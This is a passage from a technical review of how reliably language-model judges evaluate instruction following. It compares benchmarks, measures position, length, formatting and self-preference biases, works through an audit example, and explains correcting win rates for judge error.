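The F1 of 0.909 on followed constraints is not far above the score of around 0.85 that a judge would get by always answering "followed". Scores on violations differ much more between judges. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.681, fairly close to the human 0.744, while Llama 3.3 70B scored less than half the human score.

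The dedicated reward models did badly. The best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2, had a rank correlation of 0.133, although it scored 88.1% on LLMBar's misleading pairs, the same as DeepSeek V3.2.

### When a checklist helps

Every general model in the table that was tested with both methods ranked responses better on average with the checklist than by comparing whole responses. But on single requests with no earlier conversation, Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better comparing whole responses (0.589 against 0.561), as did DeepSeek V3.2, and GPT-5 mini did about equally well either way. For these three judges, the advantage of the checklist came from longer conversations and system prompts. On longer conversations, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.599 with a checklist and 0.460 without one.

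This makes sense, because a requirement from several messages back is easy to overlook. But people had corrected the checklists in IF-RewardBench, so the judge did not have to find the requirements itself. A judge that writes its own checklist may gain less.

Judges did worst when instructions conflicted. About a fifth of the instructions with a system prompt came from a test in which the developer and the user often want incompatible things. In one example, the developer's system prompt requires three bullet points, four sections and at least two words in capitals, while the user asks for five bullet points, two sections and no words in capitals. The system prompt has priority, but most judges preferred the response that obeyed the user. On these instructions, the rank correlation was −0.474 for DeepSeek V3.2 and −0.568 for GLM-4.6, both far worse than guessing. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5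 mini scored only 0.161 and 0.211.

### What RubricEval found

Many constraints in IF-RewardBench are easy to check. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) set out to collect difficult ones in *RUBRICEVAL*. They started with 20,685 checklist items from existing benchmarks and responses from nine open models, then had four models check each whole checklist: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an experimental version of DeepSeek V3.2. They discarded every item on which all four agreed.

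The four models then checked the remaining items one at a time. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label and the item joined the EASY set, which has 2,034 items. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four models' arguments and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 items on which those two agreed formed the HARD set, and the researchers discarded the rest.

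Pan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A judge that guesses or always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Judge | EASY | HARD |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1% |
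| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |

Many instruction-following benchmarks have used GPT-4o as their judge, but on the HARD items its verdicts gave almost no information about which response was better.

Some of the other comparisons are unfair. The top score belongs to o3, which helped to set the labels. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were at a disadvantage because they were among the four original models, and an item could enter the HARD set only if those four disagreed about it. At least one of their four verdicts on each item was therefore wrong by the final label, so their average accuracy on those verdicts could not have been above 75%. The results for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o are easier to interpret, since none of these models took part in the labelling.

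The labels are also imperfect. When two people checked a random sample of 160 items from both sets, their verdicts matched the labels 85% of the time. If 85% of the HARD labels are right, a perfect judge would score only about 85%, so Gemini 3 Pro's 83% may be close to the highest meaningful score. Alternatively, Gemini 3 Pro may share some of o3's mistakes. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human labels on the HARD items.

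### Which constraints are hardest to judge

On IF-RewardBench, judges were better at checking numbers and formats than style or situation. A situation constraint asks the model to adopt a role or setting, for example to write as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. Style and situation constraints also showed the widest gap between judges and people. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may not suit these constraints, since a response can sound more or less like Churchill.

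The way constraints are combined also affects judges' accuracy. Judges did worse when a response had to complete several tasks in order, or when the requirement depended on a condition. For example, one instruction asks for a description of a painting in English if the painting shows an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. The judge has to work out which case applies before it can check anything else.

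Accuracy also fell as instructions contained more constraints, when conversations reached four or more turns, and when stronger models had written the responses.

In RubricEval, by contrast, each of four judges was about as accurate on format requirements as it was overall, with a difference of at most 4 points in either direction. The selection of items may explain the difference from IF-RewardBench. The researchers threw out items on which the four models used to select items agreed, and those models would usually have agreed on format requirements that were simple to check.

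The judges' weaknesses also differed. On requirements about order, such as listing books from oldest to newest, gpt-oss-120b was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-4o 61.3%. A team whose instructions contain many requirements of one type could therefore choose the wrong judge if it relied on an overall score.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning appears to help judges more in newer results than in those from 2023 and 2024. When Wen and colleagues switched off GLM-4.6's thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, its rank correlation with the checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284. Pan and colleagues asked models to write a reason before each verdict. On a sample from both of their sets, this raised Qwen2.5 32B's balanced accuracy from 69.0% to 77.4% when it checked one item at a time.

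Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found no such general benefit from asking judges for reasons. Twelve judges, mostly from 2024 and 2025, compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on five criteria, including which response completed the user's request and which sounded more natural. Asking for reasons raised the average score by 1.4 points when judges considered all the criteria at once and lowered it by 1.5 points when they considered each separately. The gain came largely from three weak judges that gave more usable verdicts when asked for reasons, while six of the other nine got worse.

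These results may arise because reasoning helps when there is a definite requirement to check. A judge can count the words or look for the missing section. When it has to choose between whole responses, it may just produce arguments for the one it already prefers. Similarly, thinking made a large difference to GLM-4.6's work with checklists but raised its score on whole responses only from 0.253 to 0.270.

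### Asking more than once

A judge may change its verdict if it reads the same response again, so researchers sometimes collect several verdicts and take the majority. Wen and colleagues tried this with two models:

| Votes | GLM-4.6, with checklist | GLM-4.6, whole responses | Qwen3 32B, with checklist | Qwen3 32B, whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.460 | 0.297 | 0.298 | 0.147 |
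| 5 | 0.484 | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.165 |
| 7 | 0.484 | 0.304 | 0.298 | 0.163 |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.293 | 0.294 | 0.158 |

Accuracy stops improving at five to seven votes. GLM-4.6 with seven votes was still less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash with one, so switching to a better judge would have helped more.

Voting only removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a judge gives the right verdict on an item 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority of seven will be right 71% of the time. But voting also makes the judge more consistent on items where its usual answer is wrong. If it gets an item right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven will be right just 29% of the time.

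Using different models for the votes should help if they make different mistakes, but the five best judges in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues mostly made the same ones. Their average kappa was 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with people, and on 8.9% of the comparisons all five gave the same verdict and disagreed with the human annotator. A majority vote of the five scored 48.9, slightly below the 49.4 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored alone. Adding weaker judges lowered the score further.

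### Giving the judge less to read

Checking a whole list of constraints at once takes less compute than checking them one at a time, because the judge reads the response only once, but it seems to lower accuracy. With reasoning, Qwen2.5 32B scored 77.4% on RubricEval when it checked one item at a time and 69.9% when it checked the whole list. The gap for GPT-4.1 was larger, 82.2% against 70.4%, but that comparison is partly circular. The labels in the EASY set are verdicts that GPT-4.1 and three other models reached by checking one item at a time, which favors GPT-4.1 when it uses the same method. On the HARD items, the gap was about 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Qwen2.5 32B.

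The grading method can change a benchmark's results as well as the judge's accuracy. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and GPT-5.1 grade the same responses from one small model. When the judges checked whole lists without giving reasons, the small model's score ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they checked one item at a time and gave reasons, the range narrowed to 62–74%. The remaining 12-point gap is larger than most differences between competing models.

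Checking each criterion separately doesn't always help. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, judges that gave reasons did 3 points worse this way, though the criteria were general qualities such as naturalness rather than specific requirements.

Another way to reduce the reading is to show the judge only the part of the response that the constraint applies to. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long documents in which each constraint applied to one section, list or table. People had labelled 305 constraints, of which 78 were violated.

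| Judge and what it read | Violations found, of 78 | Followed constraints accepted, of 227 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, whole document | 10 | 224 | 77% |
| Gemma 4 31B, relevant part | 33 | 221 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, whole document | 4 | 205 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, relevant part | 49 | 131 | 59% |
| Accepting everything | 0 | 227 | 74% |

When given the whole document, both judges accepted almost everything. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the judges mostly failed to find the relevant passage, rather than misjudging it. When given only the relevant part, Gemma 4 31B, a Google model from 2026, found three times as many violations but still missed more than half.

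Qwen2.5 32B went from missing violations to rejecting good work, and its accuracy fell by 10 points. The researchers chose the items partly based on Qwen2.5 32B's verdicts, and it had rejected nearly half of those chosen, so the sample probably overrepresents its false alarms and exaggerates this change.

Goldstein and colleagues use Gemma 4 31B as the judge in their benchmark, where GPT-5.5 averages 0.96 on documents with a set outline. Simple programs check some of the constraints and the judge checks the rest. On those, a judge that misses so many violations could make a strong model look closer to perfect than it is.

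### Picking the best of eight responses

Wen and colleagues tested whether judges that do better on a benchmark also make better choices in practice. They took 300 new instructions from a chat platform and generated eight responses to each. Fifteen judges each picked the best response to every instruction, and human annotators determined what share of the constraints the chosen responses followed.

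When judges compared whole responses, the ones GPT-5 mini chose followed 85.7% of their constraints, and the ones Llama 3.1 8B chose followed 79.6%. Llama 3.1 8B had a rank correlation of zero on IF-RewardBench, so its choices were probably little better than random. This suggests that a good judge improves on random choice by about 6 percentage points. The paper doesn't give the result for a perfect judge, so we can't tell how much of the possible gain that was.

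IF-RewardBench predicted these results better than the older tests did. In 96 of the 105 possible pairings of the fifteen judges, the judge with the higher IF-RewardBench score also made the better choices, according to the published figures for whole responses. Scores on LLMBar's misleading pairs ranked the two judges correctly in 85 pairings, and RewardBench 2 scores did so in 84. Some of this advantage was to be expected, because the same kind of annotation produced both IF-RewardBench and the results it predicted.

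The checklist lost its advantage in this test. Eight of the 12 judges tested with both methods made better choices when they compared whole responses. GPT-5 mini scored 85.7% without a checklist and 83.8% with one. Ties may explain the difference. If a judge finds that three responses meet every constraint, for example, it can't use the checklist to choose among them, so the researchers used the average quality of the three. Comparing whole responses usually produces a single winner.

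### Why one judge gets such different scores

Two judges that were almost level on LLMBar are far apart on the other tests:

| Test | The judge's task | Guessing | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, misleading pairs | Choose between two responses | 50% | 88.7% | 88.1% |
| RewardBench 2, instruction following | Choose one response from four | 25% | 79.4% | 68.1% |
| IF-RewardBench, whole responses | Rank about seven responses | 0 | 0.513 | 0.288 |
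| RubricEval, HARD | Pass or fail one constraint | 50% | 79.9% | 59.2% |

Part of the explanation is that the two responses in a pair often differ more in LLMBar than in IF-RewardBench. In many of LLMBar's misleading pairs, the wrong response answers a different question, as in the cube example, so a judge that reads the instruction carefully can reject it without checking any details. In IF-RewardBench, both responses come from the same model and attempt the same task, and they may differ on only one of five or six constraints.

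The way researchers select items can make a test harder or easier for particular judges. LLMBar kept pairs that ChatGPT judged incorrectly in 2023, which a newer model may judge correctly. RubricEval kept items on which four models from 2025 disagreed, so it is hard for judges that resemble those models.

The choice of measure changes how good a result looks. DeepSeek V3.2 put about 64% of pairs in the right order, which looks better than the equivalent rank correlation of 0.288. The rules on ties also matter. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, people called 43% of pairs a tie when asked which response completed the request, and judges called ties far less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on that question, 58.5 out of 100. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so there is no human score to compare this with.

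Newer models have since overtaken all the judges in these results. The latest judges in IF-RewardBench and RubricEval are from late 2025, and no test in this section includes a judge released in the second half of 2026. Current models may well be better at finding violations, but GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash still missed most of the doubtful labels when choosing between sentences in Tang and Qu's grammar test.

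## Systematic errors behind the average, and what reduces them

Researchers can do more about a judge's errors when the errors follow a pattern. For example, if a judge tends to pick the response it sees first, they can show it every pair in both orders. But they have to find the pattern first, and they can't do that from the overall accuracy alone.

### Order of presentation

A judge reads a pair as one continuous text, so one response always comes first. Researchers can run each labelled pair in both orders to calculate the flip rate and position bias. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the responses are swapped. Position bias is the difference between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour the response shown first.

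How often a judge changes its verdict when the order of the responses is swapped can be very different from its position bias. Suppose a judge reads 100 pairs in both orders and changes its verdict on 20. If it picks the response shown first both times on 10 of those and the response shown second both times on the other 10, the effects cancel and its position bias is zero. If it picks the response shown first both times on all 20, that position gets 60% of the 200 verdicts.

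Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench. The share of verdicts favoring the first response was within half a percentage point of 50% for Claude Opus 4.6, but it differed from 50% by 8 points for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19 for Qwen 3 8B. When the two responses swapped places, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs in MT-Bench and 17% in JudgeBench, a harder test. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, so these judges might do better in normal use.

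Some of the figures should be treated with caution. If a judge never calls a tie, its flip rate must be at least twice its position bias. Llama 3.3 70B has a position bias of 5.7 points but a flip rate of 7.7%, below the 11.4% minimum, so ties or differences between the samples probably affected the results.

A separate study also titled *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a large bias in the other study. The difference may come from Soumik's test, which showed each judge two identical responses and allowed ties. A judge can easily recognize identical responses as a tie, but order may still affect its choice between different responses of similar quality. Real pairs with expert labels are therefore a better test.

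Soumik tested Zheng and colleagues' method of judging each pair in both orders and calling a tie when the two verdicts conflict. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 points. When Soumik also asked for scores on five criteria and step-by-step reasoning, the gain was 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and could be due to chance. The human labels include ties, so part of the improvement may come from the judges calling more ties rather than choosing winners better.

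### Length and formatting

Longer responses are often more complete, so length can be a useful clue to quality. But it misleads a judge when the extra length is only padding. Researchers can compare the judge's accuracy on labelled pairs where experts prefer the longer response with its accuracy on pairs where they prefer the shorter one.

Norman and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they concluded that length now has little effect in ordinary pairwise comparison. Soumik tested five of the same models on 50 pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a fair judge should have called a tie. Another set of pairs had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple way of marking headings, lists and bold text. In this table,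 0 means no preference and 1 means that the judge always chose the longer or the Markdown version:

| Judge | Preference for the longer response | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Three of the five judges clearly preferred the longer response. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one, but this could be due to chance because there were only 50 pairs.

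The two studies disagree about the same models, so the disagreement must come from how they tested them. In ordinary pairs, length varies along with accuracy, detail and other qualities, so a correlation across all the pairs can hide a length preference that appears when only length changes. The correlation also doesn't account for which response people preferred.

Penalising every long response would cause new errors. When the shorter response was a cut-off version of the longer one, each of the five judges correctly chose the complete response at least 88% of the time. The right length also depends on the task. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected human preferences on 1,752 pairs across 11 kinds of task, balanced so that neither long nor short responses dominated. A rule that always chose the shorter response agreed with people 66% of the time on questions about a supplied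 passage, but only 44% on brainstorming.

Formatting affected most of the judges more than length did. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs to find out whether Markdown just made the responses easier to read. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, but the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people comparing 30 pairs can give only a rough estimate of human preference, but the largest gaps are too wide for the small sample alone to explain.

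A team can convert both responses to plain text before the judge reads them. This works only when the instruction doesn't ask for a particular format, because the judge can't check for five bullet points once the conversion has removed them. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends using a separate judge for each criterion, so that neat formatting can't raise a response's score for factual accuracy. But judging each criterion separately doesn't always improve accuracy, as the results on constraint checklists showed.

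### Preference for its own responses

A judge may favour responses from its own model because their style resembles its own output, or because the same errors affect its judgments. For example, a model that has learned a false claim may include it in a response and then treat it as correct when judging.

A judge may often pick its own responses because it is biased toward them or because they are better. To measure the bias, researchers need expert labels, which let them compare how often the judge accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts wrong answers from other models. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *No Free Labels*, using five models as both competitors and judges. On average, the judges accepted more of their own wrong answers than of other models'. The gap was especially large when a judge had no reference answer or used its own answer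 as the reference. Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person as a reference reduced both the gap and total errors.

When Soumik had judges compare answers from Gemini and Claude, they did not consistently favour their own model family. Lyu and colleagues found that all their judges strongly preferred responses written by language models to those written by people. The judges may prefer the way models write in general, or the models' responses may have been better.

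The simplest remedy is to choose a judge unrelated to either model it compares. Some teams use a panel of judges, but different models often make the same mistakes, as the results on majority voting showed. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Otherwise, three closely related models could outvote two independent ones, even though the three add little more information than a single judge.

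### Contradictions between scores and choices

A judge may give response A a higher score than response B and then choose B when it sees them side by side. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tested this on about 10,800 pairs. When Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, its scores and choices conflicted on 23.3% of pairs. These conflicts include pairs that got equal scores but had a winner in the direct comparison, so some arose because a five-point scale is too coarse to show small differences.

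To keep more of the information, Wang and colleagues used the probability that the judge assigned to each possible score. Suppose the judge gives response A a 60% chance of scoring 4 and a 40% chance of scoring 5. It gives response B a 60% chance of scoring 4 and a 40% chance of scoring 3. Its most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are

A: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4

B: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6.

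The researchers also asked for scores on a finer scale, such as 100 points, and then converted them back. Together, these changes reduced the conflicts to 14.9% of pairs.

Pairwise choices can also contradict each other. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits all three choices. Wang and colleagues also counted it as a contradiction when the judge called A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, but not A and C. Most of the contradictions were of this second kind, which isn't always a mistake. If A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, a judge might miss both small differences but notice the larger one between A and C.

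Their remedy for pairwise choices was to add up the judge's probabilities for each verdict (win, loss or tie) across both orders, then use the verdict with the highest total. The share of response groups with a contradiction fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Agreement with human-checked labels rose by about 1 to 7 points, depending on the judge. However, a tie counted as wrong whenever one response was labeled the winner, so any method that turned ties into choices would gain something, even by guessing. The method also needs the judge's probabilities, which most of the companies in Norman and colleagues' study don't provide.

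Checking a judge for contradictions doesn't require expert labels. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SAGE, a test of whether a judge's choices are stable and fit into a consistent ranking. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) measured how well a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on separate criteria, and reported that many widely used judges don't apply their scoring rules faithfully. Such tests can identify a bad judge, but they can't show that a judge is good, because one that always picks the longer response may never contradict itself.

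### Questions the judge cannot answer

Removing all these biases would still leave errors caused by a lack of knowledge. To study these errors, Krumdick and colleagues had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, which took about an hour per question, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or unsure. A response with any error counted as incorrect. The researchers call this collection of judgments VERDICTS.

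They left out the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. From the rest they made 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to the same question. They then divided each judge's results by whether the same model had answered the question correctly itself. The figures are kappas with the experts:

| Judge | Reference answer | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it answered incorrectly |
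|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | Human-written | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Its own | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human-written | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Its own | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Human-written | 0.78 | 0.63 |

On balanced pairs without ties, GPT-4o's kappa of 0.78 on questions it could answer corresponds to an accuracy of 89%, which is fairly good. Its kappa of 0.30 on the other questions corresponds to 65%, which is poor.

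With a human-written reference, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had got wrong rose to 0.83, which suggests that its main problem was not knowing the right answer. Questions that a model gets wrong are also usually harder, so responses to them might be harder for any reader to judge.

A judge's own answer helped only when it was right. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, the drop from 0.30 to 0.16 could be due to chance, but it was certainly not an improvement. A team that asks a judge to solve the problem first can therefore expect little benefit on the questions the judge gets wrong.

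The reference answer has to be correct, but a person doesn't necessarily have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, judges marking single responses had an average kappa of 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked, and 0.69 with a human-written answer. Kappa fell to 0.21 when the researchers edited the human answer to make it wrong. Unchecked references are risky, because the researchers found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

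All of these judges are from 2024 or earlier. Current models can probably answer more of the questions, which should make them better judges of this set, but they may still have the same weakness on questions that are hard for them.

### From JudgeBench to research proposals

JudgeBench, which Tan and colleagues published in 2024, had already tested judges on hard pairs in which one response is objectively correct and the other is not. The judges of the time did badly. Norman and colleagues ran newer judges on 350 of its items, and the comparison with MT-Bench shows how much an easier test can hide:

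| Judge | Accuracy on MT-Bench | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |

These five judges score within 2 points of each other on MT-Bench but are 30 points apart on JudgeBench. Disagreement among people limits how high any judge can score on MT-Bench, but JudgeBench questions have right answers, and the best models of early 2026 find nearly all of them.

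Judges are much less reliable when nobody can look up or calculate the answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the model's true accuracy could be from about 50% to 69%, so it was probably worse than people and may have been only slightly better than guessing.

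Newer models did not close the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. A score slightly below 50% on 92 pairs gives no reason to trust a judge's choices, though it doesn't mean the judge systematically prefers the worse proposal. A reference answer can't easily fix this, because there is no single correct proposal.

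### What reference answers add to instruction following

Many instructions fall between these extremes. A request for a summary has no single right answer, but a good example may help a judge recognise another good summary. Lyu and colleagues tested this by giving judges a response written by a person. The human annotators who chose between the models' responses hadn't seen it.

| Judge | Agreement without the human response | Agreement with it |
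|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| Smallest Llama 3.1 model | 58.7% | 56.8% |

The largest gain was 3.2 points, and the weakest judge got worse. People agreed with each other 67.0% of the time on the same measure, so the stronger judges had little room to improve.

The average hides large differences between tasks. For Llama 3.1 70B, the human response raised agreement from 65% to 73% on questions about a supplied passage but lowered it from 65% to 62.5% on brainstorming. Many different lists of ideas can be good, and a judge that looks for similarity to one of them may mark down the others. Llama's agreement also fell by 5 points on fact checking, where a reference might have been expected to help, although agreement on that task rose for both GPT-4 models.

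Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found a larger gain when they also told the judge how to use the reference. They tested 11 open models on five sets of pairs, including LLMBar and the HREF data, with references written by GPT-4o. These are the average accuracies:

| Prompt | Without a reference | With a GPT-4o reference |
|---|---|---|
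| Earlier LLMBar prompts | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| New, more detailed prompts | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The detailed instructions alone added 1.4 points and the reference alone added 1.7, but together they added 6.8. Under the new prompt, the judge had to check facts against the reference and mark down material that went beyond it. On LLMBar's misleading pairs, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 74.9%. When the judges wrote their own references, average accuracy rose only 1 point, to 73.3%.

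Much of this improvement probably comes from passing some of GPT-4o's ability on to weaker models. GPT-4o scored 86.9% as a judge on the same data with the plain prompt and no reference. A team that can afford to use GPT-4o as the judge would do better than one that gives its references to a weaker judge.

Strong judges gained less. On the misleading pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.8% with its own references and 88.4% after people had corrected some of them. GPT-4.1 improved from 86.7% to 88.6%. On 319 pairs, these gains amount to about five or six extra correct verdicts.

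The gains in *No Free Labels* were much larger because the reference answers supplied facts or calculations that the judges lacked. In instruction following, the instruction itself often contains what the judge needs. Reference answers are therefore most useful for prompts with a correct answer that the judge can't produce itself.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Another common check is to run the judge several times and see whether it repeats its verdict. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) shows the limits of this check. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements, then judged whether each text followed its instructions. Each judge evaluated every text in 90 runs and gave the same yes-or-no verdict more than 99% of the time on average.

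The judges' reasons were much less stable than their verdicts. When judges checked a word limit, Shergadwala compared the word counts they gave for the same text. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and say both times that the text was within its 200-word limit. The most common justification appeared in only 19% of runs for the performance reviews and 30% for the career statements.

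If the text has 150 words, the verdict is right despite the bad counting, but if it has 205, the judge may be wrong in every run, and repeating the test will only make the wrong verdict look more certain. The study measured repeatability, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how often this happened. Judges gave more stable reasons when they had to find a specific item in the text. For example, they cited nearly the same evidence in 99% of runs when they checked whether a review mentioned a required area for growth.

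Shergadwala recommends keeping judge models for questions about meaning or tone, and using ordinary programs to count words, check file formats and find exact phrases. Programs eliminate the error in those checks.

Norman and colleagues found an even clearer case of consistent mistakes. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when it repeated its judgements, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it had the largest position bias of the 21 judges and judged only 64.5% of JudgeBench pairs correctly. A judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly consistent but, with the order randomised, right only half the time.

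Repeated runs still help find random errors. Lagonsin reports that, according to Google's guidance, large changes between runs are a sign that the scoring rules may be too ambiguous.

### A worked audit

Suppose a team has 400 pairs with expert labels and no ties. In 200 of them, one of the responses comes from a model in the judge's own family. The judge reads every pair in both orders, which gives 800 verdicts, and 704 of them (88%) are right. The team also has the judge model answer each prompt itself, and experts mark those answers. It can then divide the same 800 verdicts in four ways:

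| Group | Pairs | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order** | | | |
| Better response shown first | 400 | 368 of 400 | 92% |
| Better response shown second | 400 | 336 of 400 | 84% |
| **Length** | | | |
| Better response much longer | 140 | 263 of 280 | 94% |
| Similar lengths | 120 | 211 of 240 | 88% |
| Better response much shorter | 140 | 230 of 280 | 82% |
| **Response model** | | | |
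| Better response from the judge's family | 100 | 190 of 200 | 95% |
| Worse response from the judge's family | 100 | 158 of 200 | 79% |
| Neither from the judge's family | 200 | 356 of 400 | 89% |
| **Difficulty** | | | |
| Judge answered the prompt correctly | 280 | 532 of 560 | 95% |
| Judge answered the prompt incorrectly | 120 | 172 of 240 | 72% |

The first two rows show that the judge favors the response shown first. To see how many errors could be fixed by changing the order, the team has to look at the pairs individually. Suppose the judge is right in both orders on 328 pairs and wrong in both on 24. On 40 pairs it picks the first response both times, and on 8 it picks the second both times. Calling a tie when the verdicts conflict would remove one wrong verdict from each of those 48 pairs, but it would not correct the 24 pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders.

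The length results suggest that the judge gives too much credit to long responses, but the pairs in which the shorter response is better might just be harder. The team can check by having another expert label the same pairs without seeing the existing labels. If that expert's accuracy also falls from 94% to 82%, difficulty is the likely explanation. If the expert is equally accurate on both kinds of pairs, the judge probably has a length bias, and comparing a wordy model with a concise one will produce the one-sided errors that can reverse a result.

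The judge also seems to favour responses from its own model family. It is right 95% of the time when the better response comes from that family and 79% of the time when the worse one does. The 95% interval for this 16-point gap runs from about 7 to 25 points, counting each pair once because two verdicts on the same pair aren't independent. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but length could be the cause if models in the judge's family write longer responses. The team should check whether the gap remains among pairs of similar length. If it doesn't, switching to a judge from another family may not help, because the new judge might prefer long responses too.

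The difficulty results suggest that the judge lacks knowledge. On prompts it can't answer itself, its accuracy is 72%, which is much closer to guessing than its overall 88%. The team could supply checked reference answers for those prompts or have people judge them. If accuracy stays low with a correct reference, the judge may be misreading the responses, or the experts' labels may need rechecking.

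The more ways a team divides its data, the more likely it is to find a difference that is due to chance. It should therefore choose the groups before it sees the verdicts and test any remedy on new pairs. It also needs enough pairs in each group. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 human-rated examples for checking a new judge, which is enough to find serious problems with the prompt. But if the team had 40 pairs in the same proportions, the worse response would come from the judge's own model family in only 10 of them, too few to tell a biased judge from a fair one.

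## Correcting a reported win rate for the judge's errors

A set of pairs labelled by experts shows how often the judge errs in each direction. Those error rates are enough to estimate the win rate experts would have reported if they had read every pair. The correction adjusts only the overall win rate and can't identify which verdicts are wrong, so it doesn't help software that has to choose the best response to a single prompt.

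### Working back to the true rate

The formula for the observed win rate, with its terms regrouped, is

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity).

Subtracting the last term from both sides and dividing by the bracket, which is Youden's J, gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for judge models.

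Take the one-sided judge from earlier, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 78%, and suppose it reports a 60% win rate for model A. The correction gives

(0.60 + 0.78 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.78 − 1) = 0.38 / 0.76 = 50%.

The two models are equally good, and A's apparent lead comes entirely from the judge's errors.

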